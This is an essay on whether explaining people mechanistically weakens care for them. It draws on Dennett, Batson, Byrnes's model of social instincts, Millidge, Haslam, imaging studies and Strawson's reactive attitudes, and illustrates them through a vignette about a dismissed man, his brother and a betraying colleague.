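# Does a mechanistic understanding of people erode care for them?

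## What is a mechanistic understanding of a person, and which kinds of care could it weaken?

People explain one another in two broad ways. They cite what someone believes, wants and feels, or they cite causes and parts: a hormone, a gene, a hard childhood, a damaged patch of brain. The second kind of explanation gives a mechanistic understanding of a person. Neuroscience, genetics and psychology have greatly expanded this understanding over the past century, and as it has grown, some have worried that people who see each other as mechanisms will care about each other less. Whether they are right depends on what "mechanistic" and "care" mean, and both words have several meanings.

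A fifty-year-old man loses his job on Monday. By Thursday he has a headache that won't go away and is sleeping badly. He has stopped answering the phone, and when his brother came to help, he snapped at him.

One way to describe his week is through his beliefs and wishes. He thinks he has let his family down and wants nobody to know yet, so he lets the phone ring, and he took his brother's offer as pity. A second way is through the functions of his brain systems. The systems that detect threat have stayed active since Monday and keep his body alert, the alertness disturbs his sleep, and tiredness weakens whatever normally restrains his temper. A third way is to describe only physical events. Hormone molecules bind to receptors, ions cross the membranes of nerve cells, muscles in the jaw and throat contract, and sound travels across the kitchen.

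The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, gave these ways of describing a system their usual names and explained them with a chess-playing computer. An opponent who predicts the machine's move by working out what a good move would be in its position takes the intentional stance. A programmer who knows the code can take the design stance and work out the reply that the design calls for. Someone with enough patience could take the physical stance and trace the currents through the circuits to the printed move. Each stance assumes less than the one before. The opponent assumes that the machine is roughly rational, and the programmer assumes only that it works as designed. Someone tracing the currents assumes neither, which is why only the physical stance can predict a breakdown.

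A purely causal explanation can also include beliefs. Dennett contrasts a man whose belief that a gun was loaded caused his heart attack with a man who threw himself to the floor because he believed the gun was loaded. The belief makes the dive reasonable, but it only causes the heart attack. Similarly, the dismissed man's conviction that he has failed may be a cause of his headache, but it is his reason for not answering the phone.

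The descriptions by function and by physical events are both mechanistic. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explaining something mechanistically means identifying what brought it about, what its parts are, and how their arrangement makes them work together. For the man, the causes might include a father who measured people by their wages, and the parts include the threat and sleep systems. Prediction alone is not enough. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, and an insurer's tables might predict the man's illness very well without describing any mechanism.

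### Reduction and elimination

Suppose that neuroscientists could trace every step from the man's dismissal to the sentence he snapped. They might conclude that his humiliation is a state of his brain, which would be a reduction, or that humiliation never existed, which would be an elimination. These conclusions have very different consequences for anyone who cares about him.

Something explained by reduction is normally still real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes the standard view that if thoughts are brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real. In an example from the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, a full list of the physical and chemical conditions under which headaches occur would explain headaches, but people would still have them.

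The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* explains elimination by contrasting light with demons. Physicists identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation, and nobody concluded that there was no light. But people stopped believing in demons, because nothing in modern theories of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough for anyone to say that this is what demons turned out to be. Eliminative materialists, including Paul Churchland, expect beliefs and desires to be rejected in the same way. The entry also describes a milder possibility, using weeds as the example. Weeds exist, but gardeners classify plants as weeds according to what they want in the flower bed, so botanists have no use for the category.

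Learning about stress hormones gives a person no reason to favour elimination over reduction. Eliminativism needs the further premise that nothing in a finished science of the brain will correspond even roughly to what people call a belief or a hurt, and no particular discovery about hormones establishes that.

Mechanistic explanations often seem to leave no place for the person. Dennett imagines an otherwise normal man who cannot say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects buried hatred and a layman suspects a bet, but then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre, and both explanations fail. The mechanistic finding does rule out a reason here. If a scan showed that a small stroke had made the dismissed man snap, we would also stop attributing his anger to wounded pride. Dennett argues that such examples persuade because they are short. A lesion leaves no room for reasoning.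 An account of how an undamaged brain takes in an offer of help, weighs it against what the man believes about himself and produces an angry answer would fill volumes, and it would not show that he had no reason to be angry. Likewise, a desk calculator's wiring makes it show 108 when someone multiplies 18 by 6, and 108 is still the right answer.

The philosopher Norman Malcolm (1968) had taken the other side in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, arguing that a complete neural theory of behaviour would refute explanations by purpose. At the end of the paper, he admitted that he did not think he had proved this, but said that when he thought of a person's movements as the effects of nerve impulses, they lost for him "the aspect of action". He was describing how the movements looked to him, and his description could be accurate even if Dennett is right about the logic.

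Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, defends a position that is neither reductive nor eliminative, and finds it in Dennett's earlier work. Explanations that mention a person's pain and reasons belong to one level, and explanations that mention events in the nervous system belong to a lower level, which does not re-explain what the upper one has explained. Someone who looks only at brain states has the person "out of the picture". On this view, a brother who studies the man's scan is considering a different subject for a while, and has not discovered that nobody was in pain.

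### What might weaken

Care, in the broad sense, means being moved by someone's welfare for that person's own sake. Researchers seldom measure exactly this; they measure several related states, many of which they call "empathy". In *These Things Called Empathy*, the social psychologist Daniel Batson (2011) counted eight uses of the word. His example is a friend who has just lost her job, so his distinctions apply easily to the man and his brother.

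The brother may know what the man feels. Psychologists often call this cognitive empathy, and it is not yet care. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) points out that a good negotiator or chess player takes up an opponent's point of view to beat him. *The Good and Bad of Empathy*, in Scientific American, reports that people with psychopathy understand what others feel but lack concern for them.

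He may also share the feeling and become low himself. Alongside this, he can feel what Batson calls personal distress, which looks similar from outside. The sight of the man upsets the brother, and he wants to stop being upset, which he could do either by helping or by going home.

Empathic concern is warm feeling for someone in need, and here it is directed at the man throughout. In Batson's account, people feel it when they perceive that someone is in need and value that person's welfare. They don't have to share the person's feelings, since they also feel it for an unconscious accident victim, who may be feeling nothing. It can also rest on a mistake. The brother might be sorry for a grief that the man does not have, and would then probably help in the wrong way.

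A person can judge that someone's welfare matters without feeling any warmth towards them. A benefits officer who has seen thirty claimants since morning may feel nothing for the thirty-first and still stay late to get the payment through, because he thinks it would be wrong to leave the man without money. Batson treats the wish to uphold a moral principle as a motive separate from altruism. The psychologist Paul Bloom goes further and argues that shared feeling is a poor basis for moral behaviour and that people would do better without it, a view covered somewhat sympathetically in Scientific American. If Bloom is right, a fall in shared feeling need not be a moral loss.

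Respect for someone's choices is also different from concern for their welfare. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, describes parents who press their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli. They want what is good for her, and Darwall assumes for the sake of argument that they are right about the diet, but they fail to recognise her authority to decide for herself. On Darwall's account, her welfare is what it would be rational to want for her out of sympathetic concern, which can differ from what she wants. The brother could likewise be full of concern for the man and still fail to respect his choices, by opening his post and sending job applications in his name.

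Finally, there are what the British philosopher P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962): resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and other responses to the good or ill will people show.

A mechanistic description does not affect all of these in the same way. Some physiology might help the brother know what the man feels, for instance if he learns that sleeplessness makes everything look worse. Empathic concern depends on the man's need and the value of his welfare, and physiology contradicts neither. Respect seems more vulnerable, because if the brother attributes the refusal of help to an overactive threat system, he has an easy excuse for overruling it. Resentment is vulnerable too, but the man may be glad of the change, and it would be odd to say the brother cares less because he has stopped being angry.

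Describing someone by beliefs and wishes doesn't guarantee care either. Dennett's example is a hunter who stalks a tiger by asking what he would do in its place. The hunter takes the intentional stance, but he intends to shoot the tiger. Dennett therefore adds the personal stance, in which one also makes a moral commitment to the system. He thinks that nobody can take the personal stance without the intentional stance, and that a gardener's tenderness for flowers doesn't count as the personal stance. If he is right, a mechanistic view would remove the basis for moral commitment if it replaced the intentional stance, but not if people held both views.

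### Three claims in one word

The claim that mechanistic understanding "erodes" care may mean any of three things, each of which can be true while the others are false. The psychological claim is that people who take up the mechanistic view come to care less. The justificatory claim is that the view gives them a reason to care less. Strawson had both in mind when he asked what effect a belief in determinism "would, or should" have on our attitudes. The concept-shift claim is that care is tied to a concept of persons that is absent from a better model of the world.

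Suppose the brother reads about stress physiology for a month and notices that he now listens to the man somewhat as a mechanic listens to an engine. He still thinks the pain matters as much as before, and he still sees the man as someone with beliefs and wishes. He would like his old warmth back. The psychological claim is true of him, but he has found no reason to care less, and his concept of a person hasn't changed.

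To illustrate the justificatory claim, suppose the man weeps every evening and a neurologist traces the weeping to a nerve disorder that produces tears without sadness. The brother now has a reason to feel less sorry about the tears, though he may feel just as sorry because tears are hard to ignore. The diagnosis explains a single symptom and doesn't change the idea of a person. The general form of the claim is much stronger: a causal account of anyone's behaviour, however healthy the person, would be a reason to care less about them. An argument for that needs a premise connecting having causes with mattering less, and this premise can't be derived from the physiology. Even a sound argument might change nothing in practice. Strawson thought human beings incapable of lasting detachment "even if some general truth were a theoretical ground for it".

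The concept-shift claim is the least familiar, and an analogy with weeding helps explain it. A gardener has instructions to pull up the weeds and an old handbook with a chapter that lists them. Someone replaces the handbook with a scientific flora arranged by species, which describes every plant in the garden more accurately but has no heading for weeds. The instruction no longer identifies any plants to pull up, even though nobody has argued against weeding and the gardener has not become fonder of weeds.

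What happened with weeds could also happen with persons. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* discusses a Martian super-scientist who can predict a typical human being without mentioning beliefs or desires. Critics of Dennett use the Martian to object that, on his theory, whether someone has beliefs depends on who is looking. Suppose that this Martian once had a settled kindness towards anything with wishes, and that its new physics has no entry for wishes. Its kindness might lapse. This problem is called an ontological crisis. It can happen even if the physics does not eliminate wishes, because they could all still be there for anyone who looked, as the dandelions are in the flora. The problem would be more serious if, as Dennett suggests in *Conditions of Personhood*, counting as a person depends partly on someone's taking a certain attitude towards you. The Martian would then have withdrawn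 part of what made the human being a person in its dealings with him.

People could learn a great deal of neuroscience and stay as kind as they were, because they would still need to think about each other's beliefs and wishes to hold a conversation. Dennett wrote in 1973 that people hardly ever know enough about an individual's physiology to predict behaviour from it, and gave the surgical treatment of epileptic seizures as one of the few exceptions. However much the brother has read, he still has to guess whether the man will pick up the phone.

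## How do social instincts recognise a person?

On the drive home after his offer of help went wrong, the brother pictures the man alone in the kitchen with the phone ringing, and his stomach sinks. Nobody else is in the car, so he has no face or voice to react to. His feeling comes from a thought made of things he has learned, such as what a dismissal means and how the man is about money.

Genes can build a brain that recoils from pain, because pain arrives along nerves whose position the genes can fix in advance, but they can't encode a particular man or the loss of a job. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes (2022) describes this problem using a two-part model of the brain. The cortex and several other areas start life with random connections and learn from experience, so a person's knowledge becomes an enormous store of unlabelled patterns. The hypothalamus and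 brainstem hold circuits that the genes specify. These circuits produce responses such as hunger, alarm and pleasure, but they don't represent concepts.

Suppose an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid, and it stings. Some pattern of activity in your cortex represents the remark, but your genes cannot have wired those particular cells to the sting, because the cells came to represent the acquaintance only after you met. Learning doesn't explain much either, because it needs a signal that marks the right answers, and that signal also needs explaining. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. He came to it through AI safety, because somebody may one day build a machine that learns as the brain does and would want it to care about people. He concedes that a critic could take the puzzle as a reason to reject his two-part model of the brain.

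### From a face to a feeling

Fear of spiders illustrates the solution Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). The brainstem, he supposes, contains a crude detector for small skittering shapes. It also fires at centipedes, and it misses an odd-looking spider that sits still. When it fires, the body tenses and attention turns to the shape. In and around the amygdala, groups of cells act as predictors. Each takes in whatever the cortex is currently representing and predicts the brainstem's reaction, and the actual reaction then corrects the prediction. After a few encounters with spiders, a predictor fires at webs, at the word "spider" and at a certain corner of the basement. Its output can trigger the reaction by itself, which is why people get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them.

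The shift in attention ensures that the person learns to fear the spider. Without that shift, someone who was daydreaming about dinner when the spider appeared might come to dread dinner instead.

Byrnes thinks the brain handles people in a similar way. Innate detectors respond to faces, gait, voices and touch, and each can switch on a signal that sets off social feelings. He calls this signal the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of one's own species. Predictors learn to switch the flag on when the person is absent, so it can come on in an empty car.

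The flag marks only that somebody is there, so Byrnes adds a brief empathetic simulation to explain how the brain registers what they feel. Normally the cortex's model of bodily feeling has to match the body's own sensations. When the flag comes on, he suggests, the brain stops attending to those sensations for a fraction of a second, and the model settles into whatever fits the rest of the current thought. The brother is thinking about the man in the kitchen, so it settles into something like misery. One of the brother's predictors has learned from his own bad days that this state of the cortex goes with displeasure, and it fires. The hypothalamus and brainstem now have two usable signals, the flag and the predictor's output, which together amount to "someone else is unhappy".

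A separate predictor anticipates what is likely to happen to the onlooker. An employee with a tyrannical boss grows tense whenever she approaches, even if she is relaxed. This predictor learns that response from what he sees. Another predictor, which learns only from what he himself feels, picks up whether the boss seems tense.

The resulting reward depends on whether the brain has the other person down as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them, which Byrnes ties to a quick jump in the onlooker's own arousal. Put as rough arithmetic:

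reward ≈ (friend or enemy) × (stakes) × (how pleased the other person seems)

The first term is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and the last is negative when the other person is suffering. A friend's suffering is therefore unpleasant to you, while an enemy's is pleasant. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the reward Sympathy Reward when the other person is a friend who is thinking about something other than you. When the friend is thinking about you, he says, the same circuit makes it pleasant to be liked.

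This simulation is much quicker than what people usually mean by empathy. Byrnes compares it to the way seeing a chair brings the concept of a chair to mind, whether we want it to or not, and he thinks it feeds envy and gloating as readily as compassion. His account has trouble explaining sympathy for Batson's unconscious accident victim, since the circuits he describes can respond directly only to what someone seems to feel. Byrnes could reply that seeing the injuries brings pain to mind whatever the onlooker believes, but sympathy would then depend more on our first impression of a person than on what we know about them.

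### How much of this is established

Byrnes regards the detectors and predictors as "rock-solid" and feels fairly good about the simulation, but he calls the circuits for particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know where in the brain the flag is, though he guesses it is in a group of cells in the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for it by locating the brainstem's face detector and following its connections.

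The best independent evidence concerns faces. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* (2023) reports that newborns look longer at face-like patterns than at the same patterns upside down. A common objection is that most of these babies had already had several hours to see faces. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, therefore studied newly hatched chicks alongside human newborns, because an experimenter can ensure that a chick has never seen a face. They describe converging evidence from several species that some newborn vertebrates are disposed to look at the head region of living creatures.

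According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, studies with still pictures find that human babies prefer faces at birth, mostly find no preference between one and three months, and consistently find one after three and a half months. Very young babies' responses vary enough to hide a real preference, but one study found one at two months by showing each picture for at least 40 seconds.

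Newborns may be responding to something other than the face itself, since contrast, brightness and coarseness of detail all affect how long they look at a pattern. When experimenters swap black and white, newborns no longer show a preference for upright faces, but *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) treats this result as inconclusive because the swap may make the pattern harder to see. This uncertainty matters little for Byrnes's account, since he expects innate detectors to pick out simple blobs and movements. A bigger gap in his evidence is that these experiments measure where babies look, not whether a face triggers a signal that sympathy depends on.

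Movement alone can make people see an agent. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap for a door. Only one student described it in purely geometrical terms. The others saw living things, usually people, who chased, fought and hid. *Evolutionary and Neural Bases of the Sense of Animacy* (Lorenzi and Vallortigara, 2021) lists features that automatically trigger the detection of a living creature, including static cues, such as a head, and distinctive ways of moving. The 1944 experiment doesn't show how much of the students' response was innate and how much they had learned from watching people.

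Animal studies don't settle the later steps either. Rats will release a trapped companion if they are friendly with it, which fits the friend-or-enemy term, but Byrnes points out that rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding without any simulation.

The model is also very flexible. A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people sometimes feel compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes answered that the enemy label can change within a second or two as attention moves to a different aspect of the person. He acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, and doubted that psychological experiments could settle such questions. Because the model can explain both pity and gloating by a shift of attention, it predicts little until somebody can measure that shift or find the cells.

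### Five ways for sympathy to fail

If the model is roughly right, sympathy can fail at several points. Byrnes lists five:

- The onlooker isn't thinking about the other person at all.
- He is thinking about the person, but in a way that leaves the flag off. He might be looking at a deformity instead of the face, or he might see the person as an automaton.
- He sees the person as an enemy, so that the suffering seems good.
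- He sees the person as unimportant, which weakens sympathy without ending it.
- He thinks the person is doing well when they aren't.

A person can accept a causal theory of behaviour without seeing people as automatons in Byrnes's sense, which involves a gut impression that someone isn't acting from felt desires. Heider and Simmel's students knew they were watching triangles but still saw a chase, and people feel for teddy bears that they know to be cloth. In both cases, knowing what the thing is made of does little to change how it strikes them. The brother could agree with everything in a textbook on stress and still have the flag come on when he hears the man's voice. The textbook is more likely to weaken his sympathy through the first item on the list, because he isn't thinking about the man while he studies a chart of hormone levels.

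People also have a motive to let sympathy fail, because, as with Batson's personal distress, they can end the unpleasant feeling without helping. The easiest way is to look away, but Byrnes thinks people also talk themselves into seeing the sufferer as an enemy, a nobody or a non-person. He is puzzled that anyone keeps looking, and suggests they do so partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate and partly because anxiety pulls their attention back. This motive makes it harder to conclude that mechanistic talk causes coldness, even if the two go together. An exhausted carer may start to describe patients as malfunctioning systems because he can't stand any more of their distress.

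Byrnes also speculates about how a whole class of objects could stop triggering social feelings. He suggests that a first photograph would seem alive and a little creepy to someone who had never seen a realistic picture of a face. Photographs don't affect us this way, he thinks, because we have seen thousands of them with no other sign that anybody was there. He compares the change to exposure therapy for a fear of heights. He applies the same idea to the ancient Near East, where people fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit one another. The psychologist Julian Jaynes argued that these figures, often carved with oversized eyes, helped worshippers hear the gods speak. He also argued that the practice largely ended in the centuries around 1000 BC, when a monument might show an empty pedestal where an older one had shown a god on a throne. Byrnes wonders whether realistic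 statues had simply stopped feeling alive, perhaps as cities grew and writing spread. He takes the history from Jaynes and says he isn't able to check it.

If people did lose this reaction to statues, then on Byrnes's account they lost it by repeatedly seeing faces that belonged to no living person. They probably didn't lose it by learning something new about stone, since the masons had always known what statues were made of. Ordinary dealings with living people don't train the reaction away, because living people respond. A job in which one meets people only as scans and case numbers might weaken it somewhat.

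### Does empathy come free with learning?

Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that empathy is a by-product of learning in general, which would make all this machinery unnecessary. Nobody can experience every situation, so the brain has to learn a reward model that estimates how good or bad an unfamiliar one would be. It also uses the same concepts for oneself and for others, because separate concepts of pain, for example, would take about twice the storage and data. The brain's representation of "he is in pain" is therefore similar to its representation of "I am in pain", and because the reward model treats similar things similarly, his pain seems bad too. This misgeneralisation, as Millidge calls it, would give even an animal with purely selfish rewards some feeling for others.

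The theory predicts that empathy is common among mammals and strongest towards those most like oneself. Millidge cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock, and surveys in which people felt more empathy for species more closely related to their own.

*Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes's reply, argues that if empathy were only a spillover from similar experiences, learning would soon remove it. A child who likes tofu may be drawn to feta because they look alike, but only until her first bite. In the same way, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the sight brings no warmth to the baby's own skin, so the reward model registers an error and corrects itself. Adults do not confuse eating tofu with watching someone else eat it, which leaves them hungry. Yet people will submit to torture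 out of empathy, so some mechanism must prevent the correction. In Byrnes's own model, the relevant predictor learns only while a person is attending to his own bodily feelings, so it learns nothing while he is simulating someone else's.

Byrnes had already raised the objection in the comments on Millidge's essay, using chocolate as the example, and Millidge conceded much of it. He replied that people often do lose empathy with age and experience, and that where they keep it, the brain may have a further mechanism that rewards them for a friend's happiness or a rival's pain. Byrnes accepts that the overlap between "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy" is permanent and may be an ingredient in whatever evolution built. Byrnes has the stronger argument about lasting motivation, since Millidge's further mechanism is the sort of thing Byrnes says is needed. Another commenter suggested that such a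 mechanism may be unnecessary, because for an animal that depends heavily on its group, the welfare of others really does predict its own. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits when their situation changes, as he did when he grew up forbidden to drive but started without hesitation once he was old enough.

If Millidge is right, the effect of a mechanistic view on empathy depends largely on how much a person sees others as similar to himself. Someone who regards other people as mechanisms and himself as something grander should lose empathy, but someone who applies the same neuroscience to himself still sees them as similar. On Byrnes's theory, similarity isn't enough. Someone who thought of everyone, including himself, as clockwork could still lose his sympathy if people seen that way no longer switched on the flag.

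### Seeing a person as a machine

Byrnes's automaton is close to what social psychologists call mechanistic dehumanisation. In *Dehumanization*, Nick Haslam (2006) described this as denying people the qualities that separate humans from machines, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity, agency and depth, so that they seem cold, rigid and interchangeable. He distinguished it from animalistic dehumanisation, which denies people what supposedly separates humans from animals, such as refinement, self-control and reason. Haslam associated the animalistic form with disgust and the mechanistic form with indifference, and he found examples of the mechanistic form in medicine and in writing about technology.

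A mechanistic explanation need not deny anyone these qualities, since a reduction normally keeps what it explains.

It might still be difficult to do both kinds of thinking at once. Anthony Jack and colleagues (2013) tested this in *fMRI Reveals Reciprocal Inhibition between Social and Physical Cognitive Domains*. They scanned 45 students working on social problems, which asked what somebody was thinking or feeling, and physical problems, which asked how inanimate objects would behave. They presented each kind in 20 written passages and 20 video clips to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of reading or watching. During social problems, activity rose in regions that deal with other minds and fell below its resting level in regions used for mechanical reasoning. Physical problems produced the reverse. Activity in the two sets of regions also tended to move in opposite directions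 while the students were resting. Jack and colleagues concluded that the brain itself limits how far people can do both kinds of thinking at once.

The experiment did not measure concern for anyone. Its physical problems were about objects, so it did not test how people think about a mechanism inside a person, as a doctor does when asking why a patient weeps. Explaining grief by its causes may draw on both sets of regions. *Seeing Human*, a second study from Jack's group that year, came closer to testing this by scanning people while they looked at pictures and heard stories that likened humans to machines or to animals. It reported that the patterns of brain activity for the two comparisons were partly distinct and partly overlapping.

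Other imaging studies bear on the idea indirectly, but none tested it. Before Jack's experiments, *Social Distance Evaluation in Human Parietal Cortex* (Yamakawa, Kanai and colleagues, 2009) found that judging social compatibility and judging physical distance engage a common brain region. In *Cooperative and Competitive Contextual Effects on Social Cognitive and Empathic Neural Responses* (2018), people solved spatial problems alone, with a partner or against an opponent. Compared with working alone, cooperation increased activity both in regions for thinking about minds and in regions for spatial reasoning, but this result narrowly missed the usual statistical threshold after correction for the number of comparisons. The task also gave people a reason to think about the puzzle and the partner together, and a comparison with solo work cannot show whether activity in either set of regions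 fell below its resting level.

*In our own image* (2015) compared the brain activity of people watching two humans interact with that of people watching a human and a robot. One region associated with thinking about minds, at the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes, responded more to the two humans. Several others in the same broad network, including parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, responded more to the human with the robot. Viewers evidently still did some social thinking when a robot was involved, and the odd pairing may have given them more to work out.

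Even if Jack and colleagues are right about the conflict, they observed only a momentary effect. The students spent a short time on each problem and switched between the two kinds throughout the session. A surgeon might think about nothing but blood vessels for three hours and then talk kindly to the family. For the effect to last, repetition would have to either weaken the predictors, as Byrnes supposes happened with photographs, or make it a habit to look at the chart and not at the patient. Testing this would require following people over months or years, not just recording clinicians' reactions right after they read a biological explanation.

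A lasting change might also leave the first reaction intact. Millidge describes a study that used magnetic recordings of brain activity in Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents who had grown up amid the conflict. Both groups showed an initial burst of empathy for people on either side, and their response to the other side fell only afterwards. Years of hostility had taught them to suppress the reaction but had not removed it. If learning to see people as mechanisms works in a similar way, the brother may feel little after an evening with his textbook, but still feel his stomach sink, as it did in the car, when the man rings him back.

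## Does explaining someone's conduct require giving up the attitudes we take toward persons?

The man has found out why he lost his job. In the spring he had told Graham, a colleague and friend of twenty years, about a costly mistake he had made and quietly fixed, and Graham told their manager. The man is furious when he rings his brother back. His brother, who has been reading about stress all month, starts to explain what might have been going on in Graham's brain, and the man hangs up.

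The best-known answer to whether such an explanation should end the man's anger is P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*. Philosophers at the time were arguing about determinism, the thesis that earlier causes necessitate everything that happens, including what people do. McKenna and Russell describe the main positions in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*. Incompatibilists held that people deserve blame only if they could really have acted otherwise, which determinism seems to rule out. Compatibilists held that people are free when nothing compels them, and they justified blame by its good effects on future conduct. Strawson agreed with the compatibilists that determinism was no threat to blame, but he thought their justification left out something vital, because people who resent an injury are not usually trying to change anyone's future conduct. He began instead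 with what resentment and gratitude are like for the people who feel them.

### The participant and objective attitudes

If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but the contempt provokes a resentment that the accident doesn't. Strawson uses this example to show how much people care about one another's attitudes. Taking the participant attitude means treating someone as a fellow party to a relationship and expecting some goodwill from them. This attitude includes gratitude, resentment, forgiveness, hurt feelings and the love that two adults feel for each other.

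Someone who takes the objective attitude toward another person sees them as a case to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid. He can talk and even negotiate with them, but he can only pretend to reason or quarrel with them.

Strawson says that the "objective" attitude can include repulsion, fear, pity and some kinds of love, so it need not be cold. It excludes only the feelings that depend on treating the other person as answerable. Parents, in his account, take a mixed attitude to a young child. They manage a tantrum, and they also rehearse the reproaches and thanks that the child will one day understand. Managing the tantrum doesn't mean they care less. Resentment, as Strawson points out, does limit goodwill, and it makes people readier to accept the suffering of the person they resent. If the man came to regard Graham as a patient, he might well wish Graham better than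 he does now.

The objective attitude doesn't guarantee concern either. Strawson says that when we take it, we may handle people in our own interests, society's or theirs, so a devoted nurse and a cynical campaign manager could both take it.

People usually take the objective attitude towards someone whose illness or immaturity rules out an ordinary adult relationship. They can also take it for a while towards a normal adult, as an aid to policy, out of curiosity, or as a "refuge" from "the strains of involvement". The brother began reading out of curiosity and may have continued for the refuge, since reading about stress hormones is easier than dealing with a man who snaps at him. In that case, he wanted distance before he had the explanation, and the explanation gave him a way to act on that wish.

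### Three explanations of a betrayal

Strawson distinguishes considerations that excuse an act from considerations that exempt the agent, though the second term comes from later writers. Graham would have an excuse if he hadn't known that the mistake was a secret, or if the manager had forced him to talk. Either excuse would show that the act involved less ill will than it seemed to, and the man could drop his resentment while still thinking of Graham as a friend who owes him loyalty. An exemption would give the man a reason to stop expecting loyalty from Graham at all, for a time or for good.

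Graham's wife tells the man that their daughter has been in hospital and that Graham had hardly slept for a month. Strawson treats severe strain as a temporary exemption, the kind people mean when they say "He wasn't himself". We mostly deal with people under normal stress, so what they do under abnormal stress is weaker evidence of how they regard us. The man may resent Graham less when he hears this, but how much less should depend on what the strain actually did. Exhaustion could easily explain letting a secret slip over lunch, but it is a poor explanation for booking a meeting with the manager and bringing notes.

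Then a scan finds a brain tumour. If it has damaged Graham's ability to remember a promise or to care who gets hurt, the man will probably feel pity instead of resentment. Graham is exempt because those abilities are damaged. A tumour that affected only his hearing would be just as physical but would not exempt him. If a surgeon removes the tumour and Graham recovers, his behaviour will still have causes, but the man can reasonably expect loyalty from him again. Strawson makes the same point about psychoanalysts, who suspend blame in the hope of making the suspension unnecessary. If the objective attitude were appropriate simply because behaviour has causes, no treatment could end it.

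In the last version, the scan is clear, Graham has slept well, and neuroscientists give a complete causal account of his healthy brain up to the meeting. It describes how he remembered the man's confidence, noticed that a promotion was coming up, thought about what would happen to his friend, and went in anyway. If anything, this makes things worse for Graham, because it describes in detail the indifference the man resents. *Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel, 2022) quotes a later passage in which Strawson says that when someone could easily have helped others and didn't, being told that it wasn't in the person's nature to help would strengthen our disapproval.

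### Could determinism exempt everyone?

Strawson's argument that determinism gives no reason to abandon resentment generalises from cases like these:

1. Resentment is out of place when the act showed no ill will, or when the agent is incapable of ordinary adult relationships.
2. Determinism does not imply that nobody ever acts from ill will, and it does not imply that everyone is incapable of such relationships.
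3. Determinism therefore gives no reason to stop resenting people in general.

Strawson supports the second half of premise 2 by saying that abnormality cannot be the universal condition. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, objects that this confuses abnormality with incapacity. If an epidemic blinded everyone, blindness would be normal, but nobody could see. A sceptic about responsibility claims that everyone lacks some capacity that blame requires, and Russell thinks Strawson says too little about such capacities to refute this.

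The philosopher Rajendra Prasad objected instead to the step from the premises to the conclusion. Determinism might by itself make resentment inappropriate, without making anyone ignorant or ill. Premise 1 would rule this out only if it listed every reason for withdrawing resentment, and Strawson had not shown that it did. In 1995 Strawson conceded that the argument was either invalid or question-begging. According to De Mesel, this seems to be the only time Strawson withdrew an argument from *Freedom and Resentment*. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Hieronymi still thinks that philosophers have underestimated his reasoning. On her reading, a central point is that determinism would be true of everyone at all times.

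Strawson replaced the withdrawn argument with a list of what acting freely involves. Nothing overwhelming compels the agent. He has the means and the opportunity to act otherwise, he knows what he is doing and sees other possibilities, and he chooses based on his own beliefs and values. Strawson found nothing in this list that conflicts with every event having a cause. Graham meets all the conditions in the version where his brain is healthy, and probably fails some of them in the version where he has a tumour. Both cases involve causes, so the list explains our different reactions better than causation alone does.

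Strawson's son Galen, also a philosopher, thinks no such list is enough for what he calls ultimate responsibility. In *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, he told Sommers that you do what you do because of the way you are, so to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you would have to be ultimately responsible for the way you are. He thinks you can't be, because even if you deliberately changed yourself, the wishes that led you to do it came in the end from your genes and upbringing. Graham may have worked hard to become ambitious, but something he didn't choose first made him want to be.

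This bears on the man's anger only if resentment presupposes ultimate responsibility. Galen Strawson said that people can feel even an intense desire for revenge without believing in it. In reply, Sommers argued that resentment does presuppose ultimate responsibility. He compared Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, with a mouse that causes the same deaths by getting into the building's wiring and starting a fire. The victims' families would grieve just as much in either case, but they wouldn't need to see the mouse punished. Strawson then granted that the normal human desire for revenge does involve the belief, though he still thought that people in cultures with ritualised feuds might be an exception.

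He may have conceded too much. The mouse lacks ultimate responsibility, but it also lacks malice and doesn't know it is killing anyone, and either would explain why nobody resents it. A fair comparison would need a bomber with McVeigh's knowledge and malice who hadn't ultimately made himself the way he was. By Galen Strawson's own argument, McVeigh was such a bomber, and people resented him.

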